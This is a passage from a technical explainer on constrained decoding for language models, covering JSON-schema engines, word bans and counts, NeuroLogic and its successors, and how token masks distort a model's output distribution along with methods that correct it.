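| Outlines | 86% | 59% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 29% | 9% | 9% |

OpenAI's engine ran with OpenAI's own model, and the other engines ran with the small Llama 3.2 1B. OpenAI's engine rejected most schemas but almost always produced valid output for those it accepted. Outlines mostly failed because it ran out of time.

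XGrammar failed differently, by letting invalid JSON through. On an official set of test cases covering 45 features of JSON Schema, it did so for 38 features, compared with one for Guidance. But Guidance rejected schemas for 25 features, compared with 3 for XGrammar. An engine that ignores a feature looks more capable than one that refuses it, but leaves the model to follow that part of the schema without help.

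Three of the four people who wrote the llguidance article also worked on JSONSchemaBench, and this overlap may have favoured Guidance. The results are also from early 2025. By May of that year, OpenAI had switched to llguidance, and Moskal and colleagues say the switch increased the range of schemas OpenAI supports.

In the 2026 PSC study, XGrammar classified 100% of the JSON samples correctly and llguidance 99.9%. These scores mainly reflect the masks, because the researchers turned the schemas into grammars with a script, which couldn't translate every schema.

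### Banning a word

Blocking the token for "cat" doesn't stop a model from writing the word. It can still write "c" and then "at", or "ca" and then "t". If a tokenizer includes every single byte, there is always another way to spell a word. Roush and colleagues saw models build words from pieces even when a single token was available.

An automaton that reads characters solves this problem, because it reaches the same state however the tokenizer splits the word. It can also track many words at once. XGrammar-2 uses the Aho–Corasick automaton, a method from 1975, to search free text for many tool names, and the same method can search for banned words.

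"Category" is harder, because a ban on "cat" shouldn't rule it out. After the model writes "cat" at the start of a word, the mask has to allow letters but block spaces, punctuation and the end-of-sequence token, so that the model can write "category" or "cats" but can't stop at "cat". This obeys the ban but may force a bad choice. After "She stroked her cat", the model can no longer choose "pet", and "cats" may be the best word left. The Taboo study avoided this by letting the model back up to before the forbidden word.

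### Forcing a word count

A decoder can also enforce an exact word count. To get exactly ten words, the automaton counts the words generated so far. The mask blocks the end-of-sequence token until the tenth word, and then blocks any further word.

Applied to the eleven-word sentence about rain from the start, this mask could produce:

Soft rain falls on dark roofs, filling silent streets till.

The mask produces the right word count but leaves the sentence unfinished, because it doesn't steer the model towards a good ending. If the model would naturally stop after eight words, the mask forces it to add two more to reach ten.

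Counting also makes automata large, since a simple automaton needs separate states for each possible count. Schemas that limit the length of a string or list cause the same problem, and Outlines often took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to prepare schemas with features such as list limits. XGrammar-2 stores the count as a number instead of using separate states. In a test on JSONSchemaBench's schemas, adding this method cut the average preparation time from 535 to 5 milliseconds.

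### What providers guarantee

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported in August 2024 that a new version of GPT-4o matched the requested schema in 100% of the company's tests, compared with under 40% for an older GPT-4 model. Masks were only part of the change; OpenAI had also trained the new model to understand complicated schemas.

OpenAI promises in its current guide, *Structured outputs*, that responses will follow the developer's schema unless the model refuses or the response reaches the token limit. The older JSON mode ensures only that the output is valid JSON, which may still have the wrong keys.

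Anthropic released a similar feature as a public beta in November 2025 and made it generally available in February 2026, according to its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the feature uses constrained decoding to guarantee that responses match the schema, and the supported models include Claude Fable 5.1. A related setting gives the same guarantee for tool names and inputs.

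Both companies support only part of JSON Schema. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* lists limits on numeric values and string length as unsupported, so a developer can require a "summary" field but can't make the decoder keep it under 200 characters.

Providers also handle unsupported limits differently. dottxt's *Supported JSON Schema Features* warns that requests with unsupported schema keywords fail. Databricks' *Structured outputs* states that its service doesn't enforce limits on length or size. A failed request is safer than output that a developer wrongly assumes has passed every check. Developers who need such limits should run their own verifier on the output.

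### What can still go wrong

A mask guarantees valid output only if the model ends the text. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves this guarantee by showing that each allowed token leaves a valid way to complete the text. It does not prove that the model will end the text.

Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs* quotes a comment by OpenAI's Ted Sanders, who describes failures with these features as "rarer but more catastrophic". When the model goes wrong, it can keep generating technically valid output without ever closing the object. The user may wait a minute for it to reach the token limit, and pays for all the tokens generated.

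A model forced to write JSON can easily get stuck producing whitespace, because JSON allows any number of spaces and line breaks between elements. If the mask blocks the tokens the model would otherwise write, a line break may be the most likely token left, and each line break can make another more likely. A grammar that allows at most one space between elements prevents this loop, but the model can still get stuck inside a long string or list.

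A token limit can also cut off a perfectly good answer. The result then lacks its closing brackets, and a JSON parser rejects it.

Engines also have bugs. In the PSC study, an engine called Formatron accepted only about 67% of valid SQL queries because it rejected a common way of renaming columns. A user would see a model that, strangely, never renames a column.

The most important limit is that a valid object can contain wrong information. If an email asks for a demo on Tuesday, `{"demo_requested": false}` may still fit the schema. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) therefore measures both whether the output fits the schema and whether its values are correct.

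The PSC study gives an idea of how often very small models produce wrong values. It used 99 requests, each with a schema and a correct answer, and counted an output as right only if it matched that answer exactly. Masks based on the schemas raised accuracy from 55.6% to 68.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, from 64.7% to 67.7% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, and from 28.3% to 56.6% for Gemma 3 270M. Even with masks, about a third or more of each model's answers were wrong, and most of those must have had a valid form.

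The same is true of code. Enforcing Go's grammar didn't change how many of 160 Go programming problems each of the three models solved on the first try with greedy decoding.

Li, Rahili and Zhao extended the mask beyond grammar. Their parser tracks which variables exist and their types, so the model can't use a variable it hasn't defined or add a number to text. They used it to generate scripts for new character abilities in a video game, written in a simplified version of the language Lua. With further restrictions on the language, they could guarantee that the scripts would finish without errors, but not that the abilities would be fun to play with.

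## How does NeuroLogic decoding include and exclude words?

A token mask can keep a banned word out of a text because the ban applies at every step. It can't determine when to write a required word, which only has to appear once, at a point the rule doesn't specify. If a sentence must contain "frisbee", the decoder can block the end-of-sequence token until the word appears, but a model that gives "frisbee" a low probability at every step may keep writing other words. Forcing the word in at once makes the sentence start with "Frisbee", whether or not that makes sense.

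Another option is to run an ordinary beam search and keep only the finished texts that contain the word. This could take an impossibly large beam if only improbable texts contain it, as Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) point out in *Guided Open Vocabulary Image Captioning with Constrained Beam Search*. NeuroLogic decoding, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2020, handles required and banned words in a single search. It builds on three earlier methods.

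### Giving improbable words a chance

Anderson and colleagues wanted their model's image captions to mention objects that were absent from its training captions, such as zebras. A separate program tagged the objects in each picture, and the decoder had to include the tags in the caption. Their method, constrained beam search, keeps a separate beam for every combination of rules satisfied so far. If a caption must include "chair" or "chairs" and also "desk" or "table", there are four beams, for captions that satisfy neither rule, only the first, only the second, or both. Partial captions compete only with others in the same beam, so a caption that includes an improbable required word doesn't lose its place to captions without it. In one case, the caption changed from describing a close-up of a cow to "A zebra standing in front of a zoo enclosure."

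The number of beams doubles with each rule, so ten rules need 1,024 beams. Grid beam search, introduced in Hokamp and Liu's *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search* (2017), needs far fewer because it groups partial texts only by how many required tokens they contain. Hokamp and Liu tested it on translation by simulating a user who supplied up to three missing words at a time. After three rounds, the English to German score rose from 18.4 to 43.9 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many word sequences a text shares with human versions. Some of this gain was automatic because the supplied words came from the human translation.

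The drawback is that texts with different required words now compete. Suppose a sentence needs "run" and "javelin". A partial text with "run" will usually be more probable than one with "javelin", so the second drops out and the decoder has to fit "javelin" in later. Papay and Klinger (2026), in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, measured this bias on CommonGen word sets with Llama 3.1 8B. They hid the required words from the prompt, so only the decoder enforced them. The correlation between how common a word is and how late it appears was −0.28, meaning that common words tended to come first. They then subtracted an estimate of the difficulty of the missing words from each partial text's score:

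score = ln P(text so far) − cost of the missing words

The cost is the sum of −ln p over the missing tokens, where p is a token's average probability in earlier outputs. This reduced the correlation to −0.06 and produced more probable sentences.

*Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation* (Post and Vilar, 2018) introduced the third method, dynamic beam allocation. It keeps one beam of fixed size and divides its places among the groups that grid beam search would use. With ten places and four required tokens, each of the five groups gets two places, and any places a group can't fill go to other groups. Translating a sentence took about 0.6 seconds regardless of the number of required words, roughly three times as long as without constraints. But a small beam has few places to divide. With a beam of five and four randomly chosen required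 words, the translations scored worse than unconstrained ones, even though the required words came from the correct translation.

The table compares the methods' running times for a text of N tokens, a beam of size k and C required words of one token each. The last two columns give the number of partial texts the model must extend at each step when k is 10.

| Method | Running time grows with | 5 required words | 10 required words |
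|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained beam search | N × k × 2^C | 320 | 10,240 |
| Grid beam search | N × k × C | 60 | 110 |
| Dynamic beam allocation | N × k | 10 | 10 |
| NeuroLogic | N × k | 10 | 10 |

The differences are smaller in practice, probably because a GPU can extend many texts at once. With five required words, constrained beam search took Papay and Klinger 47 seconds per text, and grid beam search took 21.

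### Writing the rules as clauses

NeuroLogic takes its rules as a list of *clauses*. Each clause is a set of conditions joined by "or", and each condition either requires or bans a phrase. A text complies if it satisfies every clause. For example, a sentence that must use the verb "juggle" in some form and must not use "smile" has two clauses:

(juggle or juggles or juggled or juggling) and (not smile)

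This format can express any combination of "and", "or" and "not". For example, the clause (not nuts or allergy) means that a menu may contain the word "nuts" only if it also contains the word "allergy".

Ideally, the decoder would find the most probable text that satisfies all L clauses. NeuroLogic replaces this strict condition with a penalty. For a request x, it looks for the text y that maximizes:

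P(y | x) − λ′ × ∑ (1 − Cᵢ), for i from 1 to L

Cᵢ is 1 if the text satisfies clause i and 0 if it doesn't, so the sum counts the broken clauses. A probability is never greater than 1, so when λ′ is above 1, a text with fewer broken clauses always scores higher than one with more. Among texts that break the same number of clauses, the more probable one scores higher.

The decoder can't check every possible text, so it runs a beam search and tracks which of four states each clause is in.

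| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible unsatisfaction | Unsatisfied, but a later word can fix it | "juggle" hasn't appeared yet |
| Irreversible unsatisfaction | Unsatisfied for good | "smile" has appeared |
| Reversible satisfaction | Satisfied, but a later word can break it | "smile" hasn't appeared yet |
| Irreversible satisfaction | Satisfied for good | "juggle" has appeared |

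A clause that mixes requirements and bans can pass through several states. The clause about nuts starts reversibly satisfied, becomes reversibly unsatisfied when the menu mentions nuts, and becomes irreversibly satisfied once "allergy" appears.

### One step of the search

At each step, the decoder extends every text in the beam with every token in the vocabulary. It then chooses the next beam in three stages:

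1. **Pruning** discards candidates with an irreversibly unsatisfied clause. It also discards those that don't rank high enough on both probability and the number of satisfied clauses.
2. **Grouping** puts candidates together if the same clauses are irreversibly satisfied.
3. **Selecting** ranks the candidates within each group, then takes the best remaining one from each group in turn until the beam is full.

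The ranking score rewards a candidate for having started a required phrase:

score = ln P(text so far) + λ × (share of the phrase already written)

If several required phrases are under way, the largest share counts. With "apple tree" as the required phrase, a text ending in "apple" has a share of one half. (The 2020 paper gives the first term as the probability of the latest token. The version here follows the same group's 2021 restatement, which matches what beam search normally compares.)

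Take the two clauses about juggling and smiling, a beam with two places and λ = 1. Suppose the tokenizer splits "juggle" into "jugg" and "le", and there are three candidates:

| Candidate | Probability | ln P | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clowns love to smile | 0.020 | −3.91 | – | discarded |
| Clowns love to jugg | 0.004 | −5.52 | 0.5 | −5.02 |
| Some clowns juggle | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0 | −6.91 |

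Ordinary beam search would keep the first two. NeuroLogic discards the first because it contains "smile", and the other two fill the beam.

A fourth candidate, "Clowns love to laugh", has probability 0.006 and a score of −5.12. It hasn't satisfied the "juggle" clause, so it belongs to the same group as "Clowns love to jugg". It is the more probable of the two, but the reward gives "Clowns love to jugg" the higher score. "Some clowns juggle" has the lowest score of the three but is kept because it is alone in its group. Without groups, "Clowns love to laugh" would replace it, and the only text with a finished "juggle" would be lost.

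When the search ends, NeuroLogic returns the highest-scoring text among those that satisfy the most clauses.

### Results on CommonGen

The main test was CommonGen, in which a model must write one sentence using about four given words. 1,497 sets of words were held back for testing. Any inflection of a word counts, and coverage is the average share of the required words that a sentence includes.

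NeuroLogic raised a fine-tuned GPT-2's coverage of the required words from 82.2% to 97.7%. If the model includes each word independently, about 91% of sentences with four required words would contain all four, up from 46%. Models that already had high coverage had less room to improve, and BART's rose from 95.0% to 98.7%.

The most striking result is for the original GPT without fine-tuning, which went from 8.4% to 97.4%. The low starting score is weak evidence about GPT's ability, because the untuned model ignored the list of words and wrote about something else. But the result does show that a decoder can enforce a rule that the model doesn't follow at all on its own.

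Earlier methods achieved nearly the same coverage, so NeuroLogic's advantage is the quality of its sentences. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021) compared all these methods in *NEUROLOGIC A\*esque Decoding* and had people rate 100 sentences from each. The table also includes results for ordinary beam search, taken from the 2020 paper, and for A\*esque, their proposed extension of NeuroLogic.

| Model and decoder | Coverage | BLEU-4 | Human rating (out of 3) |
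|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuned GPT-2** | | | |
| Beam search | 82.2% | 24.7 | – |
| Constrained beam search | 97.6% | 20.6 | 2.23 |
| Grid beam search | 97.4% | 18.4 | 2.01 |
| Dynamic beam allocation | 97.5% | 18.7 | 2.15 |
| NeuroLogic | 97.7% | 26.7 | 2.50 |
| NeuroLogic A\*esque | 97.8% | 28.2 | 2.59 |
| **GPT-2 without fine-tuning** | | | |
| NeuroLogic | 96.7% | 24.7 | 2.50 |
| NeuroLogic A\*esque | 97.1% | 28.6 | 2.70 |

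The three older methods lowered BLEU compared with ordinary beam search, while NeuroLogic raised it. None of them reached full coverage, even though dynamic beam allocation prevents a text from ending until it contains every required word. Some of the missing 2% or so may therefore come from length limits or from the program that matches inflections.

Lu and colleagues also tested rules that require some words and ban others. For recipes, they required every listed ingredient and banned all the others in the dataset. Coverage of the listed ingredients rose from 86.5% to 95.8%, and extra ingredients fell from 14.3 to 0.6 per hundred listed. The paper calls this a guarantee against extra ingredients, but some still appeared. For translation into German, they required the correct gendered form of a job title and banned the other, which raised gender accuracy from 60.5% to 91.0%.

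### Looking ahead

NeuroLogic rewards a required phrase only once the model has started writing it. But an earlier word can make the phrase much easier or harder to fit in. If a sentence must contain "snow", for example, "winter" is a better choice than "summer".

A\*esque adds an estimate of the future, an idea it takes from A\*, a classic algorithm for finding short paths. For each candidate, the model writes a few more tokens as a trial. The decoder checks how probable each missing phrase is at every point in the trial and adds the best value it finds to the score:

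λ₂ × ln(highest probability of a missing phrase)

Suppose "summer" has probability 0.4 and "winter" 0.2. In the trial text, the probability of "snow" reaches at most 0.001 after "summer" but 0.1 after "winter". With λ₂ = 0.25, "summer" scores −0.9 − 1.7 = −2.6 and "winter" scores −1.6 − 0.6 = −2.2, so "winter" ranks higher. The decoder then discards the trial text and repeats the process at the next step.

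A\*esque produced more sensible sentences than grid beam search or NeuroLogic. Given "dog", "scrub", "soap" and "water", grid beam search produced "Soap and water scrubbed dog with a towel." NeuroLogic described a dog scrubbing its own paws, and A\*esque described a man scrubbing the dog. The gains were largest without fine-tuning. People rated A\*esque's sentences from the untuned model higher than those from any fine-tuned version. When an untuned GPT-2 had to write questions containing given keywords, keyword coverage rose from 90.6% to 100%.

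The price is extra computation, since a five-token trial means up to five more model steps for every candidate it scores. Lu, Welleck and colleagues also tried trials that follow several continuations at once, but on CommonGen they used only the cheapest kind with the untuned model because of the computational cost. Longer trials don't always help either. Results improved up to about five to seven tokens and then got worse, probably because a guess about the distant future is unreliable. (Some later methods use a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text, to estimate the future instead.)

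### What the search can miss

Like any beam search, NeuroLogic can discard the beginning of a text that would have turned out well. It returns the text that satisfies the most clauses, so its output can still break a rule, whereas masking a banned token guarantees that the token never appears.

NeuroLogic also needs the model's next-token probabilities and control over which partial texts to extend, so people can run it on open models but not on closed chatbots. *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (2026) puts its rules in the prompt instead, noting that most commercial services return only text.

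A third criticism, from Zetsu, Arase and Kajiwara (2024), is that bans are too easy to satisfy, because nearly every token in the vocabulary avoids the banned words. Their paper, *Edit-Constrained Decoding for Sentence Simplification*, used NeuroLogic's code to replace difficult words with easier ones. They argue that a short, probable text can look successful early on and leave no room for the required words. Their example is the fragment "are old." as a simplification of a sentence about ageing artisans. It avoids the banned words and includes "old", but leaves out who is old.

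Their version penalizes a candidate that uses a banned word, but gives no reward for just avoiding it. It rewards a replacement such as "craftsmen" only where the banned word "artisans" was competing for the same place. With rules taken from human simplifications, this method outperformed on all three datasets an earlier one that used ordinary requirements and bans. On the Turk dataset, SARI, a standard measure of simplification, rose from 50.7 to 55.4.

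Most of the gain came from adding the right words. On Turk, the addition component of the score rose from 10.8 to 21.0, while the deletion component rose only from 66.4 to 68.7. That fits the claim that required words were being left out, but it isn't clear that bans were the cause. In NeuroLogic, every candidate that survives pruning satisfies all the plain bans, so those bans can't affect how the survivors rank against each other. Linking each new word to the place of the old one may have mattered more.

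### Is it still worth using?

Lu and colleagues worked with models that couldn't reliably follow written requests. With newer models, the obvious alternative to NeuroLogic decoding is to prompt the model to use the words.

In *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints*, Mousavi and Termehchy (2023) compared the two on CommonGen, using Llama 2 7B without fine-tuning. They also tested sequential Monte Carlo, which develops several sampled texts in parallel, and used masks to force in the required words.

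| Method | Coverage | Sentences with every word | BLEU-4 | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 51.6% | 18.8% | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Prompt with two examples | 76.7% | 38.7% | 10.6 | 1.8 |
| NeuroLogic | 2.4% | 0% | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Prompt and NeuroLogic | 95.9% | 83.4% | 14.8 | 5.3 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 100% | 100% | 2.6 | 22.9 |
| Prompt and sequential Monte Carlo | 100% | 100% | 4.0 | 25.3 |

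Prompting and NeuroLogic worked much better together than either did alone. The prompt makes the required words more probable, so the search has better candidates to choose from. But when the prompt listed every inflection of every word, adding NeuroLogic lowered coverage from 42.2% to 9.4%.

The 2.4% coverage for NeuroLogic alone is hard to reconcile with the 96% that Lu and colleagues got from an untuned GPT-2. Mousavi and Termehchy attribute the low coverage to the lack of fine-tuning and write that the original experiments used a fine-tuned model, but those experiments tested both tuned and untuned models. Coverage fell further, to 1.0%, with a larger beam of 64. Different settings, such as a smaller reward for starting a required word, seem a more likely explanation.

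Stronger chat models need less help including the required words. In *CLEAR* (2025), seven methods built on GPT-4o covered 96.1% to 99.3% of the words on a harder version of CommonGen with 20 to 30 words per set. That is about as high as NeuroLogic's coverage with four words per set, although the models and test sets differ. Nobody seems to have compared NeuroLogic directly with the chat models of 2025 or 2026.

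Comparing published scores from separate papers is also unreliable. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, ran 12 systems for controlling sentiment, topic or keywords through the same tests, and most did worse than their original papers had reported. NeuroLogic wasn't among the 12.

Researchers still cite the method, and *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) covers both NeuroLogic and A\*esque. But Papay and Klinger describe prompting as the most common approach in 2026, and speed is one reason. Their grid beam search took over 200 seconds per text on CommonGen with Llama 3.1 8B, which is too slow for a chatbot. NeuroLogic is much faster, but it took more than three times as long as prompting alone in the Llama 2 test. It makes the most sense for someone who runs a small open model,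 has a long list of required and banned words, and can check the output for occasional misses.

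## Does forcing a rule distort what the model would write?

A mask guarantees valid text, but it can also change which valid text the model produces. Someone who asks for JSON presumably wants the model's most probable answer among those that fit the format, but a mask can make a very different answer the most likely.

### What undistorted output would be

The *conditional distribution* is the model's own probabilities restricted to valid texts and rescaled to sum to one. For a text x and a rule C:

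P(x | C) = P(x) / Z if x is valid, and 0 if it isn't

Z is the total probability of all valid texts, which equals the model's compliance rate when it samples freely. Every valid text's probability is divided by the same Z, so a text that was three times as likely as another stays three times as likely. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li et al., 2025) uses this property as its test of whether a decoder distorts the model's output.

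One way to sample from the conditional distribution is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely, discards invalid texts and keeps the first valid one. If a text is valid with probability Z, this takes 1/Z attempts on average, so a model that complies half the time needs two attempts and one that complies once in ten million texts needs ten million.

Masking needs only one attempt, but it samples from a different distribution. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small example from earlier research. A model writes five bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The rule allows 00000 and every string that starts with 1, which makes 1 + 16 = 17 valid strings. The model gives each the same probability, 1/32, so each should come out 1 time in 17, about 6% of the time.

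The mask allows both 0 and 1 as the first bit, and the decoder picks 0 half the time. If it picks 0, the mask then allows only zeros. The decoder writes 00000 50% of the time and each of the other 16 strings about 3% of the time.

### Where the distortion comes from

A mask checks whether a valid ending exists, but not how likely the model is to reach one. Any ending is valid if the first bit is 1, but if it is 0, the only valid string is 00000, which a model writing freely would complete only 1 time in 16. So the string should start with 1 sixteen times as often as with 0.

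The same correction works for any rule. After the text so far, s, the right probability for the next token t is:

P(t | s, C) ∝ P(t | s) × Φ(s, t)

Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, use the term future validity for Φ, the probability that the model, writing freely after s and t, produces a valid text. A mask in effect sets Φ to 1 for every allowed token. Nie and colleagues prove that this is exact only when Φ is the same for all tokens allowed at a given step.

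Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give a formula for what this does to a whole text. Let αᵢ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step i. The mask divides the probability of the chosen token by αᵢ, so over n steps:

P_mask(x) = P(x) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)

For a string that starts with 1, every α is 1 and the probability stays at 1/32. For 00000, α is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at the other four. Dividing by the product of these values, 1/16, raises the probability from 1/32 to 1/2.

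A mask favours texts that pass through points where the model would probably have broken the rule. For example, forcing a ten-word sentence about rain can give "Soft rain falls on dark roofs, filling silent streets till." Suppose each word is one token and the first nine words are already written. The model gives "till" a probability of 0.3 and "tonight" 0.1, but the probability that it then ends the text is 0.001 after "till" and 0.5 after "tonight". In the model's distribution conditioned on the rule, "tonight" is about 167 times as likely as "till", because 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0003. The mask forces the text to end after either word, so the ending probabilities have no effect and "till" is three times as likely as "tonight".

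Li and colleagues found a similar case in programming. A model had to complete a PyTorch 2.0 call that computes the rank of a matrix. It gave a 57% probability to `matrix_rank`, an old name that no longer works, 19% to the correct `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. Under a mask, `matrix_power` rose to 58%, while the correct name barely changed, at 20%. The mask allowed the token "matrix" because some valid names start with it, but then blocked "rank", which left only wrong names to choose from.

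### Why an exact correction is hard

The formula with Φ would fix all this if someone could calculate Φ. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) prove that calculating it is intractable in general, even for a rule as simple as an exact length, because computing the probability that a text has exactly L tokens is *#P-hard*. That is, it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a program can check quickly. Nobody knows an efficient method for all such counting problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

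The proof turns a known counting problem into a question about text length. The known problem, #SAT, asks how many ways of setting some true-or-false variables make a logical formula true. Given a formula with m variables, Pachet and Roy construct a model that works like this:

1. It writes m random bits, which stand for the values of the variables.
2. If these values make the formula true, it writes the end-of-sequence token.
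3. If they don't, it writes one extra token and then ends.

The text has length m + 1, counting the end-of-sequence token, only if the formula came out true. There are 2^m equally likely settings, so:

P(length is m + 1) = (number of settings that make the formula true) / 2^m

The formula "(a or b) and not c" is true for three of the eight settings of its variables, so the probability is 3/8. Anyone who could compute that probability efficiently for every such model could multiply it by 2^m to get the number of solutions.

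Here the rule is simple and each next-token probability is easy to compute, but adding up all the ways the text could continue is hard. Nie and colleagues prove a hardness result for the opposite case, where the model is trivial and the rule is complicated. For grammars with nesting, computing Φ is #P-hard in general, even if the model's next-token probabilities don't depend on the preceding text.

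These results apply less to everyday use than they may seem to. They concern the worst case, and Pachet and Roy's model is a formula checker built for the proof. They also concern exact calculation, whereas rejection sampling doesn't need to compute Φ. If a model stops at the right length 2% of the time, rejection sampling gives a perfectly faithful text after about 50 attempts. It becomes impractical only when valid texts are rare.

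The proof is about faithful sampling, not compliance, since a mask on the end-of-sequence token can always produce *some* text of length L. Pachet and Roy suggest their results explain why models often miss a syllable count by one. I'm not convinced, because a model can obey a count without sampling faithfully. For example, the countdown prompt made GPT-4.1's word counts far more accurate without using any of these probabilities.

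Pachet and Roy also point out that Φ can be calculated exactly and efficiently if a model's next token depends only on a limited number of internal states, because a program can combine those states with the rule. Language models don't meet this condition, but a simpler model used in their place can.

### Going back after a dead end

AdapTrack, Li and colleagues' method, doesn't calculate Φ in advance. It starts by assuming that every allowed opening can be completed, and revises this when it runs into forbidden tokens:

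1. The model computes its next-token probabilities, and a checker marks the invalid tokens.
2. The program lowers its estimate of Φ for the current opening and for every shorter opening that led to it.
3. This changes the probability of each token already chosen from p to a lower value p′. The program keeps the token with probability p′/p, and otherwise goes back and draws a different one in its place.
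4. It repeats this until the text is complete.

In the five-bit example, suppose the first bit is 0. The program then finds that 1 is forbidden as the second bit, so the estimate of Φ for an initial 0 falls from 1 to 1/2. The probability of that 0 falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the program keeps it with probability 2/3. The next three steps lower it to 1/5, 1/9 and 1/17. The chance of choosing 0 and keeping it throughout is:

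1/2 × 2/3 × 3/5 × 5/9 × 9/17 = 1/17

In the PyTorch example, ruling out "rank" lowers the probability of "matrix" from 60.46% to 0.55%. To match this conditional distribution, the program keeps "matrix" less than 1% of the time and usually goes back and starts on `linalg` instead.

Li and colleagues tested this on 419 functions in another library, TensorFlow. Version 2 offers these functions only under longer names. The checker had the version number, but the prompt didn't include it. The table shows how often greedy decoding produced the correct name for version 2.

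| Model | No mask | Mask | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 7.2% | 18.4% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 6.0% | 11.0% | 50.6% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 1.7% | 10.3% | 45.4% |
| CodeLlama Python 7B | 11.9% | 21.2% | 60.9% |

These gains are large, but the researchers designed the test to trigger the problem. On 1,000 real files from GitHub that call the same functions, the mask alone got 30% to 36% right and AdapTrack got 41% to 49%. Another test used HumanEval, a set of general programming problems, with a mask that prevented type errors. There, AdapTrack solved only 0.6 to 5 percentage points more of the problems than the mask alone.

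AdapTrack requires moderately more computation than masking. It ran the model about 60% more often in the version 2 test and about 20% more often when the old names were valid. It seldom needs to go back far, since a limit of four to eight tokens preserved most of the benefit.

### Looking ahead with a simpler model

Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, estimate Φ before choosing each token. Their method, GeLaTo, uses a *hidden Markov model*, which is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states. The probabilities of the next token and the next state depend only on the current state.

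They generated many short texts with GPT-2 Large and trained a hidden Markov model with 4,096 states to imitate them. The training doesn't involve the rules, so it has to be done only once for each language model.

For a given rule, a program can then work backwards from the end of the text. Take the simplest case, a required word w that is a single token. Let Mₜ(z) be the probability that w is missing from position t to the end, given that the hidden state at t is z. Then:

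Mₜ(z) = P(not w | z) × ∑ P(z′ | z) × Mₜ₊₁(z′), summed over all next states z′

After the last position, M is 1 because the word can no longer appear. For texts of 32 tokens, the program fills in about 131,000 values (32 × 4,096), which cover every possible continuation. With several required words, it needs values for each subset of words still missing, so the computation doubles with each additional word.

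The decoder multiplies the language model's probability for each token by the hidden Markov model's estimate of the chance that the rule will be satisfied. In the earlier sentence that must contain "snow", "summer" has a probability of 0.4 and "winter" 0.2. If the estimated chance of "snow" appearing later is 0.01 after "summer" and 0.2 after "winter", the products are 0.004 and 0.04, so "winter" becomes ten times as likely as "summer". NeuroLogic A\*esque also looks ahead, but only along the few trial continuations it generates.

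GeLaTo's estimate is zero for any token that leaves no room for the required words, so the method guarantees that they appear. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on CommonGen with a model fine-tuned on the task, 100% of its sentences contained every required word, compared with 93.9% for NeuroLogic and 97.9% for A\*esque. Its BLEU score was 34.1, compared with 26.7 for NeuroLogic and 28.2 for A\*esque. When the model hadn't learned the task from keywords, GeLaTo scored only slightly higher than A\*esque (29.0 against 28.6), but it took 22 seconds to generate a sentence with four required words, while A\*esque took over nine minutes.

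These scores measure sentence quality rather than faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues used beam search to look for a highly probable sentence, so they didn't test whether sampled texts come out in the right proportions. BLEU did improve as the hidden Markov model got better at imitating GPT-2, as one would expect if the estimate of future text matters.

A hidden Markov model may be too simple to imitate a much larger language model. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) raises this doubt about models such as Llama 2, which has over 100 times more parameters than the models used in earlier work. It introduces a successor, Ctrl-G, that accepts any rule written as a finite automaton. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds a stricter mask that allows a token only if a valid ending still fits within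 the token limit. This prevents JSON from being cut off before its last bracket, which ordinary masks can't do. Like Ctrl-G, the method needs a finite automaton, so it can't directly handle grammars with unlimited nesting.

### Sampling in parallel and learning from failures

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the distortion by writing many texts in parallel. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) proposed it for language models, and *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) combines it with masks. At each step, the program adds one token to every text, drawn from the masked probabilities. It weights each text by α, the factor by which the mask has just divided the probabilities. It then draws a new set of texts in proportion to these weights, so texts with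 high weights may be copied and those with low weights tend to disappear.

With 1,000 texts in the five-bit example, about 500 start with 0. The weights reduce this number to about 333, 200, 111 and finally 59, or 1/17 of the total. With only a handful of texts, the result depends heavily on luck. Dang and colleagues needed fewer texts when they proposed tokens with their stricter mask or a hidden Markov model instead of an ordinary mask.

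Grammar-aligned decoding reduces the distortion gradually. Its algorithm, ASAp, records the invalid openings it encounters and removes their probability when it generates later texts (*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, 2025). The first text is therefore as distorted as with an ordinary mask. According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), ASAp works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability, but becomes slow when there are many, because it has to discover each one.

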